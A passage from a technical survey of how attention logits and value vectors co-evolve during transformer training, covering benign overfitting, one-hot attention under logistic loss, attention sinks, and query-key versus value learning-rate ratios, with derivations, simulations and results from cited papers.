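The relative speed at which the values learn signal and noise decides between the two outcomes. Suppose that all patches get equal attention. The signal vector μ is the same in every image with a given label, so about half of the N training images push its value in the same direction, each in proportion to ‖μ‖². A noise patch occurs in only one image, and its push is proportional to its squared length, which is about σ²d for an ordinary noise patch with standard deviation σ in d dimensions. Up to constants, the ratio of the two speeds is

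N‖μ‖² / (σ²d) = N·SNR²

where the signal-to-noise ratio SNR is ‖μ‖/(σ√d). Jiang and colleagues prove that the test loss is close to zero if N·SNR² is at least of constant order. If 1/(N·SNR²) is at least of constant order, the test loss stays high. The training loss becomes small in both cases and so can't show which patches the network relies on. Halving the signal-to-noise ratio requires four times as many images to compensate.

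The values learn the signal faster when it receives more attention. Once the signal's value is sufficiently larger than those of the noise patches, the gradient shifts attention towards the signal. If the values have memorised noise instead, the gradient shifts attention towards the noise patches.

If the value matrix were frozen at its random initialization, the number of training images would not affect any patch's token score. Attention would still move towards the highest-scoring patches, but random weights would determine which patches those are. The condition on N·SNR² therefore depends on training the values.

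For the benign case, the proof divides training into three stages. Because initialization is random, the signal may not start with the highest score. During the short first stage, its value becomes at least 3M times as large in magnitude as that of any noise patch in the same image. In the second stage, the signal's value grows in proportion to time t, while its lead in logits grows like the logarithm of t². This agrees with the equation of Lu and colleagues, in which exp(a) eventually grows like the square of the embedding's length. By the third stage, almost all attention is on the signal, so the noise values receive very small updates while the training loss falls towards its target.

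Attention may be less sharp on new images because the network hasn't trained on their noise patches. The network still predicts well on them because its values learned the signal during training, while attention was concentrated on it.

Jiang and colleagues tested the condition with 2 to 20 artificial images of 16 patches each and trained every model to a loss of 0.01. The boundary between low and high test loss roughly followed N·SNR² = 1,000. SNR here compares the signal with an ordinary noise patch, but the strongest noise patch had 20 times the standard deviation of an ordinary one. Using the strongest patch instead lowers the constant to 1,000/400 = 2.5, which is close to where the signal and the strongest noise push the values equally hard.

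They also tracked the weights in two runs with four patches per image. The first run had 16 images and a signal of length 25, so N·SNR² ≈ 1,950. The attention logits and the values of the signal both grew faster than those of the strongest noise patch. The second run had 10 images and a signal of length 15, so N·SNR² ≈ 440, and the noise patch led on both measures. In each run, attention and values both came to favor the same kind of patch, but without a comparison run with frozen weights, these results can't show how much each contributed to the other's growth.

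For 20 images, a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 and a target loss of 0.01, the theorem requires about 10¹³ input dimensions, even ignoring logarithmic factors, while the first experiment used 1,024. The agreement between the experiments and the theorem's condition suggests that the condition holds in more cases than the proof covers.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a transformer with two attention layers on handwritten digits with noise around the edges. Test loss fell as the number of images or the signal-to-noise ratio increased, as the theory predicts, but the experiment did not check whether the boundary follows N·SNR². Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* that benign overfitting can appear after two gradient steps in a single softmax attention head. They likewise find that it requires a sufficiently high signal-to-noise ratio.

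## Can joint training concentrate attention where the task does not require it?

A head can often produce the same output with its attention on one token or spread over many, because training can adapt the value vectors to either pattern. Varre and colleagues prove that joint training under logistic loss still moves all the attention to one token. Their proof uses the model with output o = V s, where s = softmax(a) and the logits a and value vectors are free parameters.

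### From a matrix to two vectors

The task is to make the output o point along a fixed unit vector b, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−b·o)). The task doesn't require attention to concentrate, because the loss would still go to zero if attention stayed uniform while all the value vectors grew along b.

Only the component of each value vector along b affects the loss. This component, uᵢ = b·vᵢ, is the token's score, so u here has one entry per token and is not a prediction vector. The attention-weighted average of the scores, ū, equals b·o. For the logistic loss the error is e = γb, where

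γ = 1 / (1 + exp(ū))

is a positive number that shrinks as the prediction improves. With this error, the coupled equations for values and logits become

duᵢ/dt = γ sᵢ

daᵢ/dt = γ sᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

Because γ is positive, every score rises throughout training. (The paper's main text prints both equations with a minus sign, which would make the loss rise. The positive signs follow from the gradient.)

Comparing two tokens i and j shows how attention and scores drive each other. With Z as the sum of exp(aₖ) over all tokens,

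d(uᵢ − uⱼ)/dt = γ (exp(aᵢ) − exp(aⱼ)) / Z

d(exp(−aⱼ) − exp(−aᵢ))/dt = γ (uᵢ − uⱼ) / Z

The left side of the second equation is positive exactly when token i has the larger logit. A lead in attention and a lead in score therefore widen each other.

Varre and colleagues assume that all logits start equal and all scores start different. Their first theorem states that the order of the scores then never changes, that attention takes on the same order, and that every gap between scores grows. They prove this by multiplying the score gap between two tokens by the logit gap between them. The product starts at zero and always increases, so neither gap can later reach zero or change sign.

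By the second theorem, the loss goes to zero and the attention weight of the token with the highest initial score tends to one. For every other token j,

sⱼ / s_top ≤ 1 / (1 + δΓ/p)

where p is the number of tokens, δ is the smallest initial gap between two scores, and Γ is the integral of γ up to time t. Γ grows like log t, so the bound goes to zero, but very slowly. The top score grows without limit while the others stay bounded.

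### Frozen and trained scores for two tokens

Varre and colleagues attribute this concentration to joint training rather than to softmax alone. They do not analyse the same model with frozen values, but that case is easy to calculate for two tokens. Suppose the scores start at 0.1 and 0 and the logits start equal.

With the scores frozen, attention also becomes one-hot, as in the theorem about a single training sequence. But ū can never exceed 0.1, so the loss cannot fall below log(1 + e^(−0.1)), or about 0.644. With the scores trained, the loss vanishes. A numerical solution of the equations gives these values:

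| Time t | Attention on the losing token, frozen scores | Attention on the losing token, trained scores | Loss, frozen scores | Loss, trained scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.651 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.644 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.009 | 0.644 | 0.000001 |

Attention concentrates faster when the scores are frozen, because the loss stays high and γ, which drives the logits, never falls below 0.475. The losing token's weight falls like 1/t, as in the earlier two-token calculation with frozen values. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves a rate of the same order for a similar reinforcement learning problem, with fixed rewards in place of the frozen scores.

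With trained scores, γ itself shrinks like 1/t. The two logits always sum to zero here, so exp(a₁) − exp(a₂) equals exp(−a₂) − exp(−a₁). The lead in score and the lead in attention then drive each other at equal rates, which keeps the difference of their squares constant. With g as the logit gap,

(u₁ − u₂)² = 0.1² + exp(g) + exp(−g) − 2

Late in training, exp(g) is therefore close to the square of the score gap. The gap grows like log t, so the losing token's weight falls like 1/(log t)². Varre and colleagues state the same rate for any number of tokens. An inequality in their printed proof bounds the weight from below instead of above, but for two tokens the equation gives the rate directly.

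The claim that joint training causes the concentration should therefore be read more narrowly. Frozen but unequal scores also lead to one-hot attention, and sooner. But with frozen scores, one-hot attention is the only way to approach the lowest possible loss, while with trained scores it barely helps. If attention stayed at 50% each and only the scores trained, the loss at t = 100 would be 0.021 instead of 0.016.

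An accidental difference in the initial scores decides which token ends up with all the attention. If the scores started at 0 and 0.1 instead, it would be the second token. A smaller gap has the same effect in the limit but takes longer. With a gap of 0.1, the token with the higher initial score reaches 85% of the attention at about t = 150. With a gap of 0.001, it reaches 85% at about t = 14,000, when the loss is already near 0.0001. A practical run could easily stop before then, with its attention still spread out.

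Unequal initial logits can also change which token wins. In the two-token model, the first token wins if the sum of its leads, (u₁ − u₂) + (exp(−a₂) − exp(−a₁)), is positive at the start. For small leads, an advantage in logits counts as much as an equal advantage in score. If the second token starts 0.2 ahead in logits, it wins under joint training despite its lower score, whereas the first token would still win with frozen scores.

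### Squared loss

Under squared loss, attention concentrates only partially. Varre and colleagues analyse this case with value vectors that start at zero and attention weights that start unequal. The output now has a finite target, and the error falls exponentially as the output approaches it. Γ therefore stays finite, and the logits stop changing before attention becomes one-hot.

How concentrated attention becomes depends on how far the output has to move. Suppose two tokens start with 60% and 40% of the attention. Solving the equations gives the leading token a final weight of 64% for a target of length 1 and about 93% for a target of length 5.

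The comparison with frozen training changes when a mixture of the fixed values can reach the target. Suppose two tokens have values 1 and 0, and the target is 0.7. With the values frozen, attention settles at 70% on the first token, because any other split leaves an error. With the values trained and attention initially equal, training stops with only 54% of the attention on the first token, because the values have moved to about 1.17 and 0.15 and their weighted average is 0.7. Joint training leaves attention more evenly spread here because changes in the values remove most of the error.

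In further simulations, Varre and colleagues made the regression problem harder by fitting some directions of the output up to five times as strongly as others. The error took longer to reach zero, and attention became more concentrated. With a loss based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares predicted and target probabilities, concentration was again weaker than with logistic loss.

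### Why sigmoid attention behaves differently

Sigmoid attention computes each token's weight as 1/(1 + exp(−aᵢ)), without dividing by a sum over all tokens. Each logit then changes at the rate

daᵢ/dt = γ sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) uᵢ

This equation does not subtract the average score, so two tokens with positive scores can both gain weight, whereas under softmax a token can gain weight only if another loses it. In their simulations, Varre and colleagues found no comparable concentration with sigmoid weights or with ReLU weights, which set negative logits to zero.

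Varre and colleagues prove that the order of the scores also persists when another increasing function replaces the exponential in softmax and the results are still divided by their sum over all tokens. In their simulations, attention could become one-hot with squared logits but did not with raw logits. Whether attention becomes one-hot thus depends on the function used as well as on the loss.

### Experiments with transformers

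The proofs require the error to point along the same direction throughout training, which Varre and colleagues call a key limitation. With squared loss, this condition holds only because the values start at zero. In a real attention head, the error differs between sequences and positions. Attention still concentrated in the simulations with unequally weighted directions, which break the condition, but the theorem doesn't cover those cases.

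Varre and colleagues connect the model to attention sinks by giving every position in a sequence its own logits while all positions share the value vectors. If all positions have to produce the same output and all logits start equal, every position ends up attending to the token with the highest initial score, which makes that token a sink. It need not be the first token, because nothing in the model favours one position over another.

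They then trained two-layer transformers on an induction task. Each sequence consists of random tokens followed by a cue that refers to one of them, and the model has to output the token that came after that token. At the random positions, the best prediction is a uniform guess. They counted a second-layer head as a sink head if, at these positions, it gave more than 90% of its attention to the first token.

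Forms of attention with positive weights that sum to one had more sink heads than forms without normalisation or with negative weights. But when the loss counted only the final prediction, almost no sinks formed with any kind of attention. So softmax alone was not enough to produce them. The loss also had to favour steady predictions at the random positions.

Varre and colleagues also compared two existing 7-billion-parameter language models matched in hyperparameters and training compute, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention. On 1,000 text samples, they measured what share of each head's total attention went to its most-attended token. This share was much higher in the softmax model.

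Varre and colleagues' third experiment used a classification task where concentration has no obvious purpose. The vocabulary is divided into four separate groups, and all the tokens in a sequence come from one group, which is the label, so any single token is enough to identify it. They replaced a sequence's most-attended token with the most-attended token from a sequence of another class. In a model with one layer and one softmax head, this often changed the prediction to the other class, although all the remaining tokens still came from the original one. The effect weakened with more heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

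These experiments support the role of normalisation, but none includes a run with frozen values, so they don't test whether attention would have concentrated less without joint training.

### Sinks whose values shrink

In the theorem about logistic loss, the selected token's value grows without limit. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) describe sinks whose value vectors shrink as they form. They trained a small transformer on sequences that open with a start token. Most characters follow from the previous one by fixed probabilities, but after a "t", an "e" or a space, the model has to copy the character before that one. In a one-layer model, the MLP learned the probabilities and the attention head learned to copy.

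When there was nothing to copy, the head gave most of its attention to the start token, whose value vector was the shortest in the sequence. Softmax forces the attention weights to sum to one, but attending to the start token lets the head add almost nothing. Setting the head's output to zero did not affect the predictions that relied on the fixed probabilities.

Guo and colleagues explain this by mutual reinforcement. When the start token's value is small, attending to it does little harm, so its logit rises. As it receives more attention, errors in its value increase the loss more, so the value shrinks further.

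Their theorem covers a late stage of training in which the MLP already predicts perfectly. The other tokens' values are constant, and only the start token's logits and value vector can change. The proof treats the two halves of the cycle separately:

- With the value vector frozen at equal entries, the start token's logits grow like ½ log t. Equal entries shift all the model's output logits by the same amount, so they do not affect its predictions, whatever their size.
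- With the logits frozen at a large value, the value vector approaches one with equal entries. From a random start with 64 entries, it typically shrinks to about an eighth of its length.

The joint-training part of the theorem identifies only the points where training can stop. All of these points have the lowest possible loss, and at some of them the start token receives little attention. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not show that a sink must form, although their trained models usually formed one.

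One reason for this gap may be the assumption that every sequence contains each token equally often. The other tokens' contribution is then always the same, and the start token's value can cancel it without taking all the attention. A smaller example shows the difference. Let a head with squared loss and a target output of zero attend to a sink with value v and to one other token. The other token's value is +1 or −1 with equal probability and stays fixed because another task needs it. If s is the attention on the sink and g its lead in logits, the averaged equations are

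dv/dt = −s² v

dg/dt = 2s(1 − s) [(1 − s) − s v²]

The value shrinks faster when the sink has more attention, and a smaller value lets the logit lead grow faster. No fixed v can cancel both +1 and −1, so v goes to zero and s goes to one. The remaining attention falls like 1/(2√t), matching the ½ log t growth in the theorem. This decay is slower than the 1/t in the frozen logistic example because the loss here depends on the square of the remaining attention.

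If the other token's value were always +1, a negative v could cancel it. Starting from equal attention and v = 0.5, joint training would then stop with 68% of the attention on the sink and v at about −0.47, so v would have changed sign but hardly shrunk in magnitude.

### Evidence for the cycle in trained models

In the one-layer model of Guo and colleagues, the loss was close to its minimum after about 1,000 steps, but the start token's logit kept rising and its value kept shrinking. With ReLU attention, neither happened, and the model still learned the task.

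They found a similar pattern in training checkpoints of OLMo, an open 7-billion-parameter language model. In one layer, attention on the first token and the full stop rose quickly and then stayed between 0.9 and 1. The value vectors of all tokens shrank at first, but those of these two sink tokens became much shorter than the rest. The measurements used a single short prompt, so they show that the two changes occur together but not that each causes the other.

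Bu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers*, tried to break the cycle. They multiply each token's contribution by a gate between 0 and 1, computed from the token's own value vector. When the gate closes, the token contributes nothing even if it receives all the attention, and the gradient to its value vector vanishes, so the vector no longer has to shrink. This argument doesn't explain why training would close the gate.

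On Guo and colleagues' copying task, the gated model spread its attention more evenly, and the start token's value kept a normal length. A gate computed from the token's input representation instead of its value reduced both effects but did not remove them.

Bu and colleagues also trained two small language models, BERT and OPT-125m. The gate left BERT's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, at 4.52 and lowered OPT's from 15.95 to 15.49. After conversion to 8-bit numbers, which extreme activations can disrupt, BERT's perplexity rose to 617 without the gate but only to 4.64 with it. These results show that the models can work without such extreme activations. They do not isolate the effect of training the values, because the gate also adds a new way to switch the head off.

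Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, tested the value updates more directly. In several language models, the gradient at the first token's attention input was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. The gradients that reached it through its value vector were especially large, which agrees with the gradient formula for values that several queries share. Chen and colleagues then trained models with weakened gradients on the value path. The sinks remained, although the unusually large activations at the first token mostly disappeared. A sink therefore doesn't seem to need full-strength updates to its value, which counts against a strong version of the feedback account.

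### Do the values grow or shrink?

Both accounts follow from the same equation, dv/dt = s e, but the error points in different directions. In the model of Varre and colleagues, a larger output along b always lowers the loss, so the selected value grows. In the account of Guo and colleagues, the head should contribute nothing, so the value shrinks. The length of a sink's value vector can therefore help distinguish the two.

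For language models, the evidence favours shrinking values. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Guo and colleagues found that the start token's value vectors were on average much shorter than those of other tokens, although its representation between layers was unusually large. Varre and colleagues suggest that the growth in their model could explain such large representations. They observed this growth in a variant that uses one matrix for both the logits and the values, but that variant would not explain why the value vector itself is short.

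A short value vector can still have an effect. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the sink's value vectors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tend to point against those of content tokens, and concludes that sinks actively suppress information. This is consistent with the theorem of Guo and colleagues, where the start token's value at the end points contains a term that cancels the other tokens' contributions.

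Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that vision transformers contain more than one kind of sink. In one large model, many sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth as long as normal. Setting these vectors to zero hardly changed the model's final representations, but replacing them with ordinary values changed the representations. Sinks in deeper layers had values of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every position. Removing that contribution changed the representations substantially. This second kind resembles the shared output in Varre and colleagues' model, although its values are not exceptionally large.

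Fesser and colleagues also trained vision transformers with a gate on the attention output. The gate eliminated sinks with small values, which had occurred about 0.25 times per image, but sinks with normal values rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. Giving heads another way to switch off can therefore remove one reason for concentrated attention while leaving or even strengthening another.

### When softmax makes a sink necessary

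Some tasks require an attention sink however the model is trained. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) studies a head that must output the average of the tokens so far at a trigger token and zero at every other position. The content of every token is random except that of the start token, which is fixed.

If the head gave substantial attention to content tokens at a position where its output should be zero, their values would have to be close to zero too. But the head needs those values to compute the average at the trigger. With softmax, a sufficiently accurate single-layer model must therefore place almost all its attention on the start token at every non-trigger position. For deeper models, Ran-Milo proves only that some layer has a sink at some non-trigger position. ReLU attention can solve the task without any sink, because its attention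 weights can all be zero.

The theorem applies to any weights that solve the task, whether or not the values were frozen during training. It also offers another explanation for the sinks in the induction experiment, where a head has to copy at the cue but should have little effect at the random positions. The classification task has no positions where the head should stay inactive, so the success of single-token replacements there is better evidence that softmax attention can concentrate when the task does not require it.

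## How does the relative speed of learning change the attention pattern?

Freezing the value and output weights is the same as training them with a learning rate of zero. Ordinary training uses one learning rate for all weights, but the query-key and output-value rates can also differ by other ratios. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) varied the ratio of the query-key rate to the output-value rate and found that a higher ratio gives sharper attention at a similar loss.

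### Two numbers that describe training

The model is a single attention head that predicts the next token. Each sequence belongs to one of M classes, and the class determines the next token. For example, "cat sat on the" continues with "mat" and "dog sat on the" with "rug". The words "cat" and "dog" identify the class, while "sat" and "on" occur in every class. Each class has b tokens of its own. A sequence contains m of these class-specific tokens, n common tokens and a final query token.

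For the theorem, the class-specific tokens are orthogonal to one another. The common tokens are orthogonal to all of them and average to zero. The merged query-key and output-value matrices both start at zero. Vashisht and Ramaswamy prove that under gradient flow each matrix then grows along a fixed direction, so two numbers describe the whole of training:

- g is the lead in attention logit of a class-specific token over a common one.
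- v is the lead in output that the correct next token would have if all attention were on class-specific tokens.

The total attention on class-specific tokens is s = m exp(g) / (m exp(g) + n), and the correct token's actual lead is s·v. With separate learning rates η_v and η_g, the two numbers follow

dv/dt = η_v s / [b (exp(s v) + M − 1)]

dg/dt = η_g (M − 1) s(1 − s) v / [M b² (exp(s v) + M − 1)]

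The second rate contains v as a factor, so attention cannot change until the values have changed. Han and Ghoshdastidar proved this for the occurrence task. The denominators of both rates contain the same bracketed term, which grows as the prediction improves.

Let r = η_g/η_v. Vashisht and Ramaswamy prove that v grows like ln t and g like r(ln t)², as long as s stays below some fixed level short of one. This second growth law can only hold for a while, because a growing g eventually pushes s past any such level. To see what happens afterwards, divide the second equation by the first, as they do in their proof:

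dg/dv = r (M − 1)(1 − s) v / (M b)

This integrates to

g + (m/n)(exp(g) − 1) = r (M − 1) v² / (2 M b)

This equation has the same form as Lu and colleagues' equation linking a topic word's logit to the length of its embedding, except that its right side also contains the learning-rate ratio. While g is small, it grows like v². Once class-specific tokens have most of the attention, exp(g) grows like v² instead. The attention left on common tokens then shrinks very slowly, like 1/(r(ln t)²).

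### Equal loss with very different attention

The loss is ln(1 + (M − 1) exp(−s v)), so it depends only on the product of s and v. A head that puts half as much attention on the right tokens reaches the same loss if its values are twice as large. The ratio r determines which combination of s and v training reaches.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy simulated the equations with m = 5, n = 50, b = 50 and M = 5, where uniform attention would give the class-specific tokens 9%. Solving the integrated equation for the same setting gives these values:

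| Query-key rate divided by output-value rate | Attention on class-specific tokens at loss 0.01 | Size of v at loss 0.01 | Attention on class-specific tokens at loss 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11% | 54 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 33 | 22% |
| 1 | 36% | 17 | 44% |
| 10 | 71% | 8.4 | 82% |
| 100 | 96% | 6.2 | 98% |

For every positive ratio, s tends to one, so a frozen-value theorem that predicts complete attention has the right limit. But with equal learning rates, attention passes 90% only when the loss is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which no practical run reaches.

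Freezing one group of weights or the other gives the two ends of the range. If the query-key weights are frozen, attention stays at 9% and v has to reach 66 to bring the loss down to 0.01. If v is frozen at a positive value, attention becomes complete, but the loss can't fall below a floor, which is 0.43 for v = 2.

Diffuse attention does little harm here because the common tokens add nothing to the output, however much attention they receive. In a task where they added noise, larger values could amplify that noise too.

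### Why attention stops sharpening

In this model, sharpening attention by slightly increasing s while holding v constant lowers the loss at the rate v(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives the correct token. Early in training, this rate grows with v. With five classes, it peaks when p is about 0.58 and drops to 8% of its peak by p = 0.99.

This slows the positive feedback between attention and values, as in the earlier example with two queries, where better values left less error to drive further learning. Because the shrinking error slows both groups equally, it leaves the curve that links g to v unchanged and only determines how far along the curve training gets before the loss is negligible.

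In the fixed-attention experiment, Vashisht and Ramaswamy measured the incentive to attend more to class-specific tokens by calculating how much the loss would change if those tokens' share of attention rose by 0.005. With separate output and value matrices, the loss came close to zero even at a share of 0.2. A larger share still helped at first, but from 0.4 upwards the incentive faded quickly. With a merged matrix, the values were learned more slowly and the incentive stayed high over a wider range of shares.

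The method comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2023), in which each input is a set of images and only one image determines the label. The paper describes a virtuous cycle in which the classifier and the attention improve each other. The measurements supported this for early training, but the incentive for attention to improve faded once the classifier predicted well.

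For comparison, Vashisht and Ramaswamy also used a loss known as hard attention. The classifier predicts from each image separately, and the loss is the attention-weighted average of the separate losses. Irrelevant images can occur with any label, so this loss cannot reach zero until all attention is on the relevant image. The incentive to move attention there is small at first, because the classifier has to learn mostly from irrelevant images, but it grows as attention improves.

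They therefore trained with ordinary attention first and then switched to the hard-attention loss. With five CIFAR-10 images per input, 59% of test examples had both high attention on the right image and high probability for the right label, compared with 37% for ordinary attention alone. Accuracy was 76.6% with the switch and 75.3% without it. With twenty CIFAR-100 images per input, about 67% of test examples met both conditions with or without the switch. The gain on CIFAR-10 supports the explanation independently of the learning-rate experiments, because it came from a loss under which the incentive doesn't fade.

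### Separate matrices act like a changing learning rate

Two heads with the same learning rates can still differ in relative speed if one has merged matrices and the other separate ones. Vashisht and Ramaswamy compared all four combinations on a small version of the task, with four classes, ten tokens specific to each class and ten common tokens. They trained every model to a loss of 0.001 or less. When both pairs of matrices were separate, the head often predicted correctly with little attention on the class-specific tokens. When the output-value matrix was merged, attention mostly went to those tokens. Raising the query-key learning rate sharpened attention in all four versions.

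This happens because of the chain-rule effect described earlier for the query and key matrices, which makes separate factors grow faster where they are already large. For a single weight w whose two factors start equal and positive, separate training is slower than merged training while w is below ½ and faster above it, as if the learning rate rose with w. Vashisht and Ramaswamy prove a matrix version of this for factors that start balanced, meaning W_OᵀW_O = W_V W_Vᵀ. They also prove an analogous result for the query and key matrices.

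Theorists who merge the output and value matrices therefore slow the learning of the values late in training, when the weights are large. According to these experiments, this makes attention sharper than it would be with separate matrices, even if no weights are frozen.

### Real data

The experiments on real data used three datasets in which the relevant words are annotated. SQuAD contains questions about short passages. In the subject-verb agreement task, the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb, and in HateXplain it classifies posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Vashisht and Ramaswamy first tuned one learning rate for all the weights. They then multiplied the rate for the query-key weights only, choosing the multiplier by validation performance rather than by the attention pattern.

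| Dataset | Layers | Query-key multiplier | Test score, equal rates | Test score, faster query-key | Concentrated attention, equal rates | Concentrated attention, faster query-key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 6 | 20 | 56.11 | 56.86 | 12.65% | 42.95% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1 | 100 | 92.43 | 93.41 | 41.67% | 76.85% |
| HateXplain | 1 | 30 | 55.74 | 56.90 | 0% | 43.5% |

The score is F1 (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) for SQuAD and accuracy for the other two datasets. Attention is counted as concentrated in an example if the relevant words receive more than half of it. The confidence intervals for the test scores overlap on SQuAD and HateXplain, but the differences in attention are far larger than their confidence intervals on all three datasets.

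The effect was much weaker in deeper models on HateXplain. The share of examples with concentrated attention rose from 4.5% to 9.9% with two layers and from 8.9% to 12.9% with four. On SQuAD, average attention on relevant words rose from just 0.06 to 0.10 under another measure, which combines attention across all six layers. The size of the change thus depends on how one measures attention in a model with several layers.

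Vashisht and Ramaswamy also tested whether the predictions depended on the most-attended words. On SQuAD, removing these words lowered the probability of the model's prediction by 0.53 with faster query-key learning, up from 0.38. Keeping only these words lowered it by 0.59, down from 0.69. Both changes suggest that attention better indicated which words the model used.

They nevertheless warn that sharper attention may not faithfully explain a model's reasoning. In their own synthetic model, for example, common tokens never affect the output, so a head with 11% of its attention on class-specific tokens relies on them as completely as a head with 96%.

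### When the values learn first

Some frozen-value proofs assume that the values learn first and attention follows. In the equations for v and g, the values move first from a zero start, whatever the ratio of learning rates. But g can overtake v later in training. At a ratio of 100, it does so when v is only about 1.5 and the loss has fallen from 1.61 to 1.23.

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) calculates how large the first updates are in a model with a feed-forward layer as well as attention. In the paper's task, a trigger token occurs several times in a sequence, and the sequence ends with it. Each earlier occurrence is followed by either a target token that differs between sequences or a generic noise token that is the same in all of them. The model has to predict the token after the final trigger. A similar choice arises in natural text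 after "John gave a book to", where "the" is always plausible but a name from earlier in the text may be better.

Their simplified model has one attention layer and a linear feed-forward layer. All the trained matrices start at zero, and the vocabulary has N ordinary tokens. The early updates differ in order of magnitude:

- The feed-forward matrix receives an update of constant order. It sees the trigger directly, and the noise token follows the trigger with a fixed probability.
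- The value matrix receives an update of order 1/N, because attention is uniform and any particular token makes up only about 1/N of the average.
- The query-key matrix receives no update in the first step, since the value matrix is still zero. Its next update is of order 1/N², with one factor 1/N from the size of the value matrix and another from the rarity of each token.

For N = 65, the number of characters in their main experiment, these orders are 1, 0.015 and 0.0002. Chen and colleagues also prove that, once the feed-forward layer has learned the noise, a single query-key step raises the logits of the correct positions above the others. The resulting logit gaps are only of order 1/N³ and 1/N⁴, so the theorem shows which way attention starts to move, but not that it concentrates.

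The calculation assumes equal learning rates for the value matrix and the feed-forward layer. With a rate about N times higher, the value matrix would learn the noise token as quickly as the feed-forward layer does, but it would need on the order of N training sequences to do so reliably. Chen and colleagues also note that their analysis of the query-key update would give the opposite result if the noise token were more common than the other tokens.

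In an experiment with a full two-layer transformer, the model predicted the noise token almost every time after about five steps, while attention took longer to learn to find the target. Checkpoints of Pythia-1B, an open language model, showed a similar order. The model predicted "the" after about 10 steps but needed about 2,000 to prefer the correct name. These checkpoints show which predictions came first, but they don't separate the effect of the value weights from that of the feed-forward layers.

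### How long the values stay nearly constant

*From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, by Zheng-An Chen and Tao Luo (2025), derives a similar order of learning from small random initial weights, without assuming a particular task. If all the weights have size ε, attention is almost uniform, and the output is approximately a product of the value matrix and two MLP matrices. The gradient for each of these three matrices is of order ε². The query and key matrices affect the output only through a product of all five matrices, so their gradients are of order ε⁴. For ε = 0.01, the query and key gradients are about 10,000 times smaller than the other three.

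In the first stage, the value and MLP matrices therefore grow while attention stays close to uniform. Chen and Luo prove that, under a condition they checked in experiments, the value matrix condenses, meaning that it aligns with a single direction. This is the direction of the average of all tokens, each weighted by its sequence's label. At this point the values reflect only how tokens relate to labels, regardless of which tokens matter in context.

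The second stage is the period mentioned earlier, in which the paper treats the value and MLP matrices as constant. While the query and key matrices are still small, their equations are then linear:

dW_Q/dt = F W_K, dW_K/dt = Fᵀ W_Q

The matrix F depends on the data, the current errors and the constant values. The query and key matrices grow exponentially at rate σ, the largest singular value of F. If this singular value is unique, both matrices approach rank one when divided by their norms. So the values learned under uniform attention determine the first direction that attention takes.

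These orders of magnitude also give a rough estimate of how long the approximation lasts. When the query and key matrices have size w, attention changes the gradient for the values by order w². Summed over the exponential growth, this changes the values by about w²/(2σ), up to constants, which is 0.005/σ at w = 0.1 and 0.5/σ at w = 1. So the values stay nearly constant while attention is close to uniform, but not once it becomes clearly selective.

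Chen and Luo found both stages in a one-layer transformer on synthetic data and in a two-layer transformer on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In the synthetic experiment, the loss hardly changed during the second stage, and the query-key weights changed most. To check that the other weights kept their direction, Chen and Luo compared the singular vectors of each matrix between adjacent steps and found similarities close to 1. This test is weak because a matrix that turns slowly but steadily would also pass it. After the second stage, training entered a third stage that the theory doesn't cover.

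*From Condensation to Rank Collapse* therefore supports treating the values as constant when attention starts to learn, provided that the initial weights are small. It doesn't support keeping them constant while the query-key weights grow without bound, as the max-margin theorems do. The equations for v and g support the same conclusion. Even with a query-key rate 100 times higher, v grows about sixfold while attention on the class-specific tokens rises from 18% to 96%. In that model the values change only in size, without changing the ranking of the tokens, so a frozen-value analysis would still identify the right tokens.

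Later changes in the other weights can also undo part of an attention pattern. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) describes four stages in a small transformer, the first two of which match those of Chen and Luo. In one run, attention to the first token rose together for all tokens between steps 350 and 550. In the third stage, that attention fell again for tokens other than the first, and in the fourth the embeddings expanded into new directions. Ending the analysis after the second stage would have made a temporary pattern look final.

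The values also do not always finish learning before attention starts. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) studies a task that requires several attention patterns, each with its own matrix of features to extract from the attended positions. During training, the full model behaved first like a model that could see only 4 positions, then 8, then 12. The paper concludes that the transformer learned each pattern together with its feature matrix. On such a task, values frozen after the first stage would lack the features that later attention patterns need.

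## If later layers are trained, does it matter that the value matrix is fixed?

Some proofs fix the value matrix but train the MLP that follows the attention head. Under certain conditions, this does not limit what the network can compute, because the MLP or the token embeddings can absorb whatever a trained value matrix would have done. This is the usual defence of fixing the matrix, but it does not show that the network trains in the same way.

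### What the surrounding layers can absorb

Let c = s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ be the attention-weighted average token and W₁ the first matrix of the MLP. If nothing else enters the MLP, it starts by computing

W₁(W_V c) = (W₁W_V) c

Replacing the value matrix W_V with the identity and W₁ with W₁W_V leaves the network's output unchanged. Any other invertible matrix could also serve as the fixed value matrix, but not one that discards information. The fixed value matrix in Huang, Cheng and Liang's proof about in-context learning passes on only the labels, so no later layer could recover the rest of each token.

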